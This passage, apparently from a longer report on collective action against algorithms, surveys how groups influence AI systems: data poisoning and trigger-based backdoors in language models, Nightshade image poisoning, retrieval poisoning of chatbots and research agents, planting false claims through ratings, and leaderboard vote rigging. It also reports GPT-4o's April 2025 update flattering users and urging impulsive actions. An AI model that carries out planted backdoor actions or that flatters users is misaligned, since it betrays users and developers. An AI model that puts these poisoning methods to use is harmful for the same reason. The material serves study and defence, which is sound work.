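Most neural networks learn by a form of gradient descent, which tends to pick up simple patterns first and may never use complicated ones. This tendency, known as simplicity bias, can help a collective. Ben-Dov and colleagues created data in which the label could be predicted from one feature with a single cut-off, but from another only with several. The model relied on the first feature and made little use of the second. A collective that planted its signal in the second feature was more successful when the ordinary pattern there was more complicated, because the model had learned less of that pattern and the signal had less to compete with.

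Simplicity bias can also keep a model from learning the collective's signal. In another experiment, each example combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the collective's members planted their signal in the photograph. When the digit always matched the label, the model could rely almost entirely on the digit and mostly failed to learn the signal. The collective did better when the digit predicted the label less reliably.

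A simple feature that doesn't predict the label may be the best place for a group to put a signal. The model learns the feature early, and the feature has no existing pattern to compete with the signal. This helps the group most if the company stops training before the model has learned anything complicated. A group can exploit this only if it knows which features the model uses. Few users could find out which features a company's neural network doesn't use, though anyone can count the songs in their own playlists.

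### Training that protects privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result of training, so someone who studies the finished model should be unable to learn much about any individual in the data. Formally, the probability of any result with the record included can be at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus a tiny allowance δ, and the same limit applies with the two cases swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. If a result has a 1% chance without someone's record, a budget of 1 allows the record to raise that chance to about 2.7%. With a budget of 15, e^ε is over three million, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

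*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) examines how private training affects a collective. It uses the most common private training method for neural networks, which adds two steps to gradient descent. In each update of ordinary training, every record in a small batch pushes the model in some direction. The private version first clips these pushes, shortening any that exceed a limit C, and then adds random noise in proportion to C.

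Clipping prevents a few members with very unusual records from influencing the model more than other members. The noise can outweigh a small group's influence, but it doesn't grow with the number of members. If 50 members in a batch all push the model in the same direction, their combined influence can be 50 times one member's. A group can therefore overcome private training by getting larger.

Solanki and colleagues derive a bound for a collective that wants to move the model to a chosen set of parameters. It builds on the theorem of Hardt and colleagues described earlier and likewise assumes that members can adjust their data after each step. After long training, the model's remaining distance from the target is, with high probability, at most

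σCK / (nB).

Here σ is the noise level, n is the smallest batch size, and B is the strength of the group's pull towards the target, which increases with its share of the data. K grows with the number of parameters in the model. If the company doubles the noise, the group has to double its pull to keep the same guarantee.

The experiments tested the more familiar goal of planting a signal. Solanki and colleagues trained models on photographs, handwritten digits, résumés and bank customer records. They compared ordinary training with private training at six privacy budgets, from 15 down to 1, and ran each combination of budget and group size three times. On all four datasets, the critical mass needed for near-perfect success rose as the budget shrank. In a simple illustration, a group with 10% of the data moved the classifier's boundary under ordinary training but not under private training.

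Private training also affected the company's accuracy. With a middle setting for the clipping limit, the results were:

| Data | Ordinary training | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 86% | 61% | 57% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank customers | 82% | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that companies can't use privacy to stop a collective from having significant influence without making their own models uncompetitive. This is convincing for the photographs, but the bank's model lost only two percentage points. The loss also depends on the settings. With a lower clipping limit, the photograph model kept 57% accuracy at a privacy budget of 1, and a smaller budget still raised the critical mass.

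The figures for résumés probably understate the damage. They count yes-or-no decisions about ten skills, and a model that never predicted "database administrator" would be right about that skill for 89% of the résumés.

### Privacy against group influence

Privacy conflicts with collective action because differential privacy requires a company to ensure what Olson observed, that one more contributor makes no noticeable difference. A person who wants their own record to leave no trace in the model but also wants to help change it has conflicting goals.

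Differential privacy can protect individuals and still allow some collective influence, because its guarantee weakens as groups get larger. A privacy budget of ε for one person amounts to kε for a group of k. With ε = 1, ten people have a combined budget of 10, so their data can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. Private training is meant to hide individuals while preserving patterns that many people share, and a large enough collective creates such a pattern.

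Members may also want the privacy protection. Solanki and colleagues give an example in which a collective must pay to recruit more people if the privacy budget is small, but exposes its members to more risk if the budget is large. The collective does best with a budget somewhere in between. The numbers are arbitrary, so the example shows only that such a compromise can exist.

They also suggest that people may be more willing to join if they believe that differential privacy masks their actions. This belief would be partly wrong, because in the method they tested, the company holds the original records and adds the noise during training. The noise hides members from outsiders who examine the model, but it doesn't hide a courier from a delivery company that might punish them.

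A company could use privacy as a pretext for adopting private training that weakens collectives. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that any company has done this, though they cite research on how employers can use privacy laws to withhold workplace data from workers' representatives during collective bargaining. A pretext would be hard to prove, because a company that trains on sensitive records has good reasons to protect them whether or not its users are organised.

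### Acting on a model that is already in use

A company needs none of these defences if it doesn't train on the collective's data at all. Bhange and colleagues cite a 2022 study of people who altered their photographs to protect themselves from facial recognition. The developer could train on photographs collected before the alterations, or wait for a newer model that could cope with them. People can't change a picture once somebody has copied it, so they can't respond when the developer adapts. A company that recommends news or music has less freedom to wait, because old data soon become a poor guide to what people want.

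Bhange and colleagues therefore propose that groups change what they submit to the finished model. Their example is a photo-sharing site whose software mislabels some users' pictures more often than others', so fewer people find them. The users pool the software's labels and use them to train their own imitation of it. They use the imitation to work out a slight alteration for each kind of picture the software handles badly, and apply it before uploading. The alteration makes the correct label more likely, and the company doesn't have to retrain the model or cooperate.

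They tested this on standard image collections, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They used 1,000 pictures from the categories with the worst results, each standing for one user. When every user worked alone and could query the software up to 100 times, it labelled 55% of the pictures correctly, and the users made about 92,000 queries in total. With a shared pool of 500 queries, which five people could supply, it labelled 57% of the 1,000 pictures correctly.

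However, the shared alterations never got more than about 83% of the pictures labelled correctly, because each had to work for a whole category. Users who tailored an alteration to their own picture reached 98%, but needed 2.3 million queries. The advantage of pooling also shrank against a more efficient individual method. With 500 queries per person, pooling needed 37 contributors to do better than individuals, compared with three against the less efficient method.

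Companies can also defend against altered pictures with randomised smoothing, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in a picture. When Bhange and colleagues tested it, the defence reduced the benefit of the alterations, but even before users acted, it made the model less accurate for those it already served badly. On CIFAR-10, that group's results after acting against the defended model were barely better than if neither side had done anything.

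A company would presumably welcome more accurate labels, so it may have little reason to resist. It would have more reason if the model distributes something scarce, such as places at the top of search results, because one user's gain is then another's loss. The alterations can also cause errors. In a gender-classification test, the model answered incorrectly 65–85% of the time when the alterations were applied to the wrong kind of face. The simulated service also revealed the probability it assigned to every label. Users would have less to learn from a service that shows only its final answer, and all users would have to start again whenever the company replaced the model.

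### When both sides keep responding

In most of these experiments, the collective acts once and the company trains once. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) models a company that retrains repeatedly while its users keep adapting. For example, a job applicant might notice that everybody has started to use the same buzzwords, expect them to lose their value and choose different ones. In this setting, such foresight doesn't help individuals in the long run. The system settles sooner, but at the same point it would have reached if users had only reacted to the company's current model.

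Users who coordinate can change the predictions a system settles on. Suppose software accurately predicts that a certain job takes six hours, but workers want it to predict eight. One worker reporting eight hours makes no difference, but if they all do, the company's next model predicts eight because it is trained to match their reports.

This works because the company wants accurate predictions and the workers care only about what the predictions are. Zhu and colleagues prove that coordination achieves nothing extra if the two sides want exactly the same thing, since individuals already act in everybody's interest. The same is true if the two sides want exactly opposite things, because users then lose as much as they gain by steering the model. Zhu and colleagues also find that a larger collective isn't always better for its members.

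The company in this model never tries to detect or discount the altered data. In the example, it could check the reported eight hours against the times jobs start and finish.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models how institutions and users adapt to each other, using evolutionary game theory, which tracks how common each strategy becomes in a population. Institutions can be strict or moderate, and users can be honest or try to game the classifier. Under some conditions, the shares of moderate institutions and honest users keep rising and falling between intermediate and high levels. The paper describes this as a fairly good outcome, because users carry less of a burden while the classifier stays reasonably accurate. But the model follows whole populations, and a collective that plans several moves ahead might behave differently. Combining the two approaches would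 mean modelling an organised group against a company that tries to detect it.

### What companies report about detection

Companies have published little evidence of how well they detect coordination. Google's count of well-known Googlebombs and the Circle Chart's figure for muted streams don't show how many campaigns went unnoticed or how many ordinary users a filter caught by mistake.

Interviews give a better idea of what happens inside a company. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) conducted 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. Couriers' tactics include faking their location, swapping accounts and logging off together. Managers had to notice a tactic, decide what it meant and then choose whether to change the system, so the same behaviour could lead to different reactions.

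The platforms kept adjusting their systems through experiments, without the formal procedures that traditional employers use to handle conflict. When couriers exploited a gap, the company could close it, which made the couriers "unwitting contributors to their own control". Dasgupta and colleagues argue that each time this happens, workers may have less room to act. A successful trick may therefore stop working sooner if a group shares it widely, because the company can notice it more easily when more people use it.

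The interviews can't show how often platforms win, because managers could describe only the tactics they had discovered. Couriers may still be using others.

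## Changing what language and image models take from public content

Most people whose writing and pictures train an AI model have no account with the company that builds it. AI companies collect public pages, so anyone who can publish a page or post a comment has some chance of affecting what a chatbot tells other people. Their text can reach an answer through training or retrieval, and a group can change different things through each.

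### Two routes to an answer

In pretraining, a developer collects web pages, filters out most of them and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the remaining text well. In later stages, called post-training, the developer uses smaller, selected datasets to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. New text can affect the model only if it passes the developer's filters. The effect may take months to appear, but it can last after the page is taken down.

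With retrieval, a chatbot sends a query to a search engine, receives pages or short extracts, and bases its answer on them. A new page can influence answers as soon as the search engine lists it, and loses that influence when it drops out of the results. It affects only answers for which the chatbot searches and finds that page.

A group that wants chatbots to name a different restaurant this month needs to influence the pages they retrieve. If the goal is for a model to write well in the group's language, the group needs to influence the training data, because retrieving a few pages is a poor substitute for learning the language.

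### What 250 documents changed

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether planting a behaviour in a language model takes a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise.

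At every model size, 250 documents were enough to change the model's behavior, and 100 were not. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a phrase, and when they altered the data for a later stage of training.

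This fits the theory of planting a signal in a classifier, because no amount of ordinary text competes with a phrase that occurs nowhere else.

The 250-document result doesn't show that small groups can steer language models. One person can write that many documents, so planting the behaviour doesn't take a group. The behaviour also appears only when somebody types the phrase. Campaigners usually want to change the answers to ordinary questions, such as which company to trust, and models are trained on a great deal of other text about those.

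Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether the behaviour survives post-training. When they continued training on ordinary text alone, the switch to German gradually became less reliable.

### Does post-training remove it?

Two studies from 2026 tested this and got different results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a single harmful action that a model should take only when a certain cue is present. The action survived normal post-training with clean data, and more strongly in larger models. With the more effective of two cues, a model with 600 million parameters took the action on 13% of test prompts, and one with 4 billion took it on 93%. With the other cue, the larger model took it on only 10.5%.

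A prompt counts toward these figures if the action appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The planted text made up 0.1% of the total, about 100 million tokens, which is more than 200 times the amount in the 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 0.0005%, close to the amount in those documents, the largest model still sometimes took the action.

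Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted something closer to what a campaign might want, a preference for one company over its rival. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The researchers measured how often a model considered a statement in favour of the promoted company more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted text did so 52–55% of the time. The following table shows by how many percentage points this rose when 0.1% of the training text favoured the company:

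| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, removed most of the preference, and it removed more in larger models. The triggered action survived best in the largest models, where the preference nearly vanished. This may be because post-training contains many ordinary questions and answers that affect a model's preferences, but nothing that contradicts a rare cue. The two studies also differ in their training data and measures, and even their largest models are small by commercial standards.

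The result on preferences is more relevant to a campaign, and it is discouraging. None of these experiments tried to change a model's general values, which would presumably be even harder. Values affect the answers to many different questions, and developers deliberately shape them in post-training with data that the public doesn't write.

### How much public writing reaches a model

Before text can influence a model, it has to get into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely comments on web pages are to get in. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. They then replaced real comments with their own in copies of these pages and ran the copies through one language model's published filters.

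About 72% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Together, the three figures give an attempt on a randomly chosen page a 0.13% chance of success. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters reject most pages for reasons other than the planted text, such as length, language or quality.

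The researchers estimate that getting 250 altered pages into the final data would require trying to alter 100,000 to a million pages. They consider this feasible with automated commenting. It would be much harder for volunteers writing their own comments, since each person in a group of 1,000 would have to write 100 to 1,000 comments.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In a test, this removed nonsense but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. Graf and colleagues suggest further defences, including removing all comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. All of these would also remove sincere comments and any information found only in them.

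### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists can use Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from a team at the University of Chicago, to alter their pictures. The changes are barely noticeable to people but mislead image models that train on the pictures.

Glaze, a tool released in 2023, protects an artist's personal style. Anyone can use a few of an artist's pictures to train an existing image model to imitate that artist. If the pictures have been processed with Glaze, the model is supposed to learn a different style. In the developers' tests, which relied on artists' judgements, this worked more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% when the imitator used countermeasures. Glaze is mainly a form of self-defence, because an artist can benefit from it even if nobody else uses it.

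Nightshade, released in 2024, is closer to collective action because it is meant to damage the model for everyone who uses it. Pictures altered with Nightshade teach a model to connect a word with the wrong kind of picture, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat. In the developers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to spoil what Stable Diffusion XL produced for one such word, and the damage spread to related words. So few are enough because even a huge collection contains relatively few pictures for most words. The developers say they want to make unlicensed pictures expensive to train on, so that companies would rather pay for licences. This would give artists the kind of leverage a data strike is meant to create.

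Later tests were much less favourable. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues imitated artists whose pictures had been protected with Glaze or one of two similar tools. Simple, readily available image processing got around all three tools. In 2025 another team presented LightShed, a program that recognised pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of the alteration.

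Like people who alter photographs to avoid facial recognition, artists can't update the copies that others have already downloaded. Even so, removing the alterations takes some effort, and a company that discards altered pictures is doing what many of the artists wanted. The experiments used models that researchers had trained or adapted themselves, so they don't show whether Nightshade has damaged any commercial image generator.

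### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, has the more ambitious aim of making language models worse in general. The project gives website owners links that they can hide in their pages to lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. An anonymous source told The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. On its website, the project describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

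The finding about 250 documents gives this project little support, because those documents left the model's ordinary writing intact. General damage depends on what share of the training data is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this relationship by measuring how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text. The damage from a given share also varies with the model's size and how far its training has progressed.

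If a company trains a model on ten trillion tokens, 0.1% of the data is ten billion tokens, or about six million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Even this share may do little general harm. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, models trained on data with 0.1% planted text scored as well on standard tests as models trained without it (58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size). But the planted documents were not meant to lower those scores, so faulty code might do more damage per page.

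Getting crawlers to collect a large amount of text seems to be the easy part. In an experiment described in IETF's *Feeding the Crawlers* (2026), a website for a company that doesn't exist answered a billion requests in five months, for 969 million different pages. Five crawlers made more than three quarters of the requests. But this shows only that companies collected the pages, which they may have discarded before training.

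Landymore notes that it was still unclear how many website owners would take part and how easily companies could filter out the data. The article gives no example of a model that had become worse. If companies exclude every participating site, the result will be the same as if those sites had withdrawn their text. Fan and colleagues found that fairly large withdrawals barely changed a model's scores.

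### The president who didn't die of rabies

Retrieval has produced much clearer effects. In June 2026, members of the Reddit group r/PoisonAI posted a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance bit him. DuckDuckGo's AI search feature then repeated the story to users as fact. The OECD incident record *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the answer to the group's coordinated campaign. According to the blog post *When the Internet Lies to AI*, the feature relied on Reddit posts, a fake local news site and unrelated content.

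The group began in January. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that it had 46,000 followers by August, but some may never have posted anything, so this figure doesn't show how many people it took to produce the false answer. The word "lobotomising" in the headline is misleading, because nothing suggests that the model itself had changed. The false story gave 7 June as the date of death and the answer appeared within weeks, which points to retrieval. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the feature has since stopped giving the false answer.

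It helped the campaign that nobody else had written about the subject. Newspapers had no reason to report that a president hadn't died of rabies, so a search for those words would mostly find the hoax. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain used the same advantage on his own. He published a page on his website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs, a topic hardly anyone had ever searched for. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were soon repeating that he excelled at eating them.

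In retrieval, these cases correspond to a rare mark in a classifier's training data. They provide little evidence about subjects on which thousands of pages compete.

### When many pages compete

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) covers tests on more crowded subjects, such as investments, antivirus software and restaurants. Deep-research agents are programs that run many searches and write a report with sources. Across 176 questions, 17–23% of the pages that three openly available agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on a subject, so changing one page could affect many reports.

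The researchers intercepted the search results and added a short recommendation before passing them to the agent, leaving the real pages unchanged. In one example, they attached 12 words about an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin to a Reddit result, which led an agent to describe the restaurant as "highly recommended". When the agents received only short extracts from pages, one of which contained such a recommendation, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the promoted name. When they received a whole Reddit thread, of which the added text made up at most 4%, 30–53% still did.

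These percentages apply only when the search engine returns the altered text. On the real web, moderators might delete a comment first, or the search engine might choose a different extract. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't run the full test on commercial products, although about 12% of the sources Gemini Deep Research cited were pages written by users.

A single comment is enough in this experiment, so the number of people involved hardly matters. A group could have an advantage over one person if readers vote for its comment or several members confirm it independently, but the experiment did not test this. Businesses can use the same method. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes moderators of a Reddit group on biohacking who say that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have secretly flooded the group with posts meant for chatbots.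 A user campaign may therefore have to compete with people paid to do the same thing.

### London's best steakhouse

In October 2024, a Reddit user complained that influencers were crowding a sandwich shop at London's Borough Market. Other users responded by praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain that Londoners tend to see as an overpriced tourist trap. They called it a hidden gem for locals and claimed to have seen queues of more than 200 people. *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can’t sleepwalk into a world controlled* (Coffey, 2024) quotes the journalist Christian Calgie, who explained that the users hoped Google's AI would recommend the chain and draw tourists away from better restaurants.

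This was collective action on an algorithm, but there is little evidence that it worked. Android Authority (2024) reported that the effect on Google's AI was not yet known. A restaurant critic for The London Standard's *At the table* (2024) was turned away from a full branch that November and wondered if the ruse was working. One full restaurant on one evening is weak evidence, especially since the chain had relied on tourists for decades.

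A London Centric headline, *How a post on Reddit accidentally kickstarted the revival of Angus Steakhouse*, suggests that the campaign brought in customers. But newspapers covered the joke widely, and people may have come because they read about it. Any revival was also limited, since the chain had five London branches in October 2024 and only three after a closure reported in Time Out's *Angus Steakhouse has closed one of its iconic central London restaurants* (2026).

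Some participants could have checked whether they were influencing Google by asking it for London's best steakhouse every day, before and during the campaign, and saving the answers. The news coverage might have worked against them, because chatbots could retrieve articles explaining that the praise was a joke.

### How search companies respond

Companies can undo an effect on retrieval much faster than one on training, because they only have to change which pages the chatbot uses. By June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine, according to *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026).

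One common method is for a company to publish a list of the best products in its field and rank itself first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Google's AI answers had begun to cite such lists 38% less. When an answer did cite one, 83% of the time it left out the company that published it. A group that counts how often chatbots cite its pages may therefore greatly overestimate its influence.

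Posts by ordinary users are harder to exclude. Zhang and colleagues found that removing all user-written pages from the results stopped the manipulation but made the reports worse. Simple automatic checks for suspicious text did not reliably detect the manipulation. The host site can also intervene, but Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/PoisonAI because the group was clearly satire. DuckDuckGo's software had presented the satire as fact, although a human reader would recognize it.

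### Supplying what models don't know

Communities can also use these routes to supply facts that a model lacks. *Collective Narrative Grounding*, a paper at the Workshop on Algorithmic Collective Action, describes a way for residents to collect stories about where they live and supply them to AI systems under the community's control. The researchers held workshops with 24 residents and turned what they heard into questions. A leading language model answered fewer than 21% of them correctly without further information. The residents' stories often contained the missing facts, so a system that retrieved the stories could probably do much better.

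Like the hoaxes, such projects work better when few other pages cover the topic. If nobody has described how a neighbourhood got its name, one good page may determine what every chatbot says about it. Unlike a hoax, the page can stay up for years, because anyone who checks the facts will confirm them and neither the search company nor other users have a reason to remove it. The group can also recruit openly. Its main difficulty is that gathering accurate information and writing it up takes longer than inventing a story.

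Communities have produced training data on a much larger scale. The research arm of the AI company Cohere organised the Aya project, in which about 3,000 people in 119 countries wrote and edited some 204,000 examples of instructions and answers in 65 languages. Cohere used these examples, along with much larger collections of translated and existing data, to train a multilingual model released in 2024. It is hard to tell how much of the model's ability came from the volunteers. But the developers wanted the data and put it directly into post-training, so the volunteers didn't have to get past a web filter or worry that later training would erase their work.

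Other communities prefer to keep control of what they collect. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media asked people to record themselves reading sentences in te reo Māori. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It did not open them to every company, because it wanted Māori to decide who benefits from their language.

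A community's writing can make the most difference in small languages, because there is little other text. This scarcity also makes these languages vulnerable, and Graf and colleagues warn that planted content could more easily dominate the available text. Their proposed defences could also do the most harm in these languages, if much of what people write in them appears in comments and forums.

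## Steering chatbots through conversations, ratings and subscriptions

People who use a chatbot can influence it in ways that outsiders can't. Anyone can publish a page that the model may use, but users also supply the developer with conversations and ratings, and some pay for the service. A group of users can try to train the model through their feedback, or they can complain to the developer and cancel their subscriptions.

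### From a conversation to a reward

Developers don't have to train on a conversation as it stands. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a base model on ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A user's question may serve as the prompt, but the company decides what counts as a good answer.

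The scores often come from a reward model, a separate program that predicts which answers people will prefer. It learns from cases in which somebody chose between two answers, A and B. The usual formula gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the flattering answer's reward is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings apply to one answer at a time, so they need a different formula, but answers that more raters favor still get a higher reward.

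Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify this modest preference. The standard version multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If the two answers were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the flattering one 98% of the time.

A group therefore needs only enough raters to turn existing support for the answer it wants into a majority. If 49% of ordinary raters already prefer that answer, the group must make up just under 2% of all raters. If only 20% do, it must make up 37.5%.

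These figures assume that the company uses only the ratings. OpenAI combines several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published guidelines, and whether users like them. Suppose the frank answer scores 0.3 higher than the flattering one on the main signal, but 0.4 lower on users' ratings. If the ratings have half the weight of the main signal, the frank answer scores 0.1 higher overall. If they have the same weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, even though nobody has changed their rating.

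### Who is in the data

In autumn 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all train on consumers' chats unless the user had switched this off, and all three excluded business customers by default. Anthropic had changed its policy that August, asking existing users to choose, with the switch already set to allow training. It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years.

Under OpenAI's rules at the time, rating an answer allowed the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out. Users therefore had to choose between keeping a conversation private and using a rating to influence the model's behaviour.

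The companies don't routinely publish how many people opt out, so outsiders can't tell whether opt-outs have removed much data. Even a large withdrawal might do little damage, as in the simulated data strikes. It would also give the remaining users more influence. If everyone who dislikes flattery opted out, the ratings would come from people who don't mind it.

Of 526 people surveyed for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 76% had given ChatGPT a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but only 29% had written a comment. ChatGPT's interface collected each person's response separately and didn't let people change it later, which discouraged collective feedback. An organiser who asks members to rate certain answers can't see whether they did so or whether the company used the ratings.

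### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

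OpenAI's explanation is good evidence that ratings can help change a chatbot's behaviour for everybody, since the company knew how it had trained the model and had little reason to invent the mistake. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the new signal.

The episode also wasn't collective action, because people were approving of individual answers and, as in a spontaneous trend, had no shared aim. Many of them presumably enjoyed the compliments without wanting the result, a chatbot that compliments everyone.

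A group would find it hard to produce such a change on purpose. Every user's ratings affect a general trait such as flattery, so a group of 10,000 on a service with 100 million users would be only 0.01% of the potential raters. The group would have far more influence on how the chatbot answers a question that few other people ask.

Users' reactions also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. The results looked good, so the company released it even though some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

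Over the following weekend, OpenAI monitored people's use of the update and their reports about it, and concluded that something was wrong. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' ratings had contributed to the update, which the company reversed within four days. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

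### Planting a claim through ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one person could use ratings to teach a model something false. Users can only approve or reject the model's answers, so the simulated user got the model to produce the false claim some of the time and gave it a thumbs-up whenever it did. The researchers mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, then used the mixture to train Zephyr, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters.

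One claim was that an invented animal, the wag, really existed. Before training on the ratings, the model chose the false statement over the true one 5% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the user had phrased the requests. Guessing between the two statements would give about 50%, so the ratings eliminated the model's tendency to choose the true statement and, with the more effective phrasing, made it moderately more likely to choose the false one.

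The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most of these tests, its answers reflected its earlier training. It repeated false claims only when half of 10,000 training examples were planted, and then in 16% of its answers. Ratings were better at changing how the model wrote code. After training on 200 planted examples, the model used an insecure way of connecting to a website in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model to favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

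As with documents planted in pretraining, the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any. The training method also made a large difference. With an alternative called DPO, the invented facts appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones.

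If one account can submit 200 ratings, one person can run a campaign alone. A group helps when the company limits how much each account can contribute, because 200 people who each rate one answer look much more like ordinary users than one person who rates 200. But Hillel and colleagues simulated a company that trained on every rating it received, and did not test a commercial chatbot. A real company could ignore ratings on answers that the user had steered the model into giving, or outweigh them with other reward signals.

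### Votes on a leaderboard

Users also judge models on Chatbot Arena, a website where they compare two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into a ranking, using the same formula as the reward model above. The votes don't change the models, but a high rank is valuable publicity for a developer.

Someone who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple program could do this with over 95% accuracy for most of the models it tested. The researchers then simulated the leaderboard with old votes and calculated how many new ones it would take to move a model:

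| Change in rank | Votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, from first to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The number of conversations is so much higher because the site picks models at random, so the target model appears in only about one conversation in 60. One person holding 100 conversations a day would need more than five years to move Claude from fifth place to first, while a thousand fans would need 206 conversations each. Here a crowd has an advantage over an individual without bots, and per-account limits constrain it less.

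Votes on other models can also raise a target model's ranking, because Chatbot Arena calculates all the ratings together. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes. With 20,000 new votes, voting only when the target appeared raised it by an average of four places, while voting in every matchup raised it by about ten. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, where voters had to guess which model was which, the average gain was three to five places.

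Min and colleagues also tested ways to protect the ranking. Discarding votes against a clear favourite reduced the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven, but it would also discard sincere votes from people who preferred the weaker model's answer.

The first group of researchers worked with Chatbot Arena, which was already blocking bots and limiting how often people could vote. It was also adding logins and tests to check that voters were human. In January 2025, its operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The new measures make automated voting more expensive but would only slightly inconvenience a thousand real fans.

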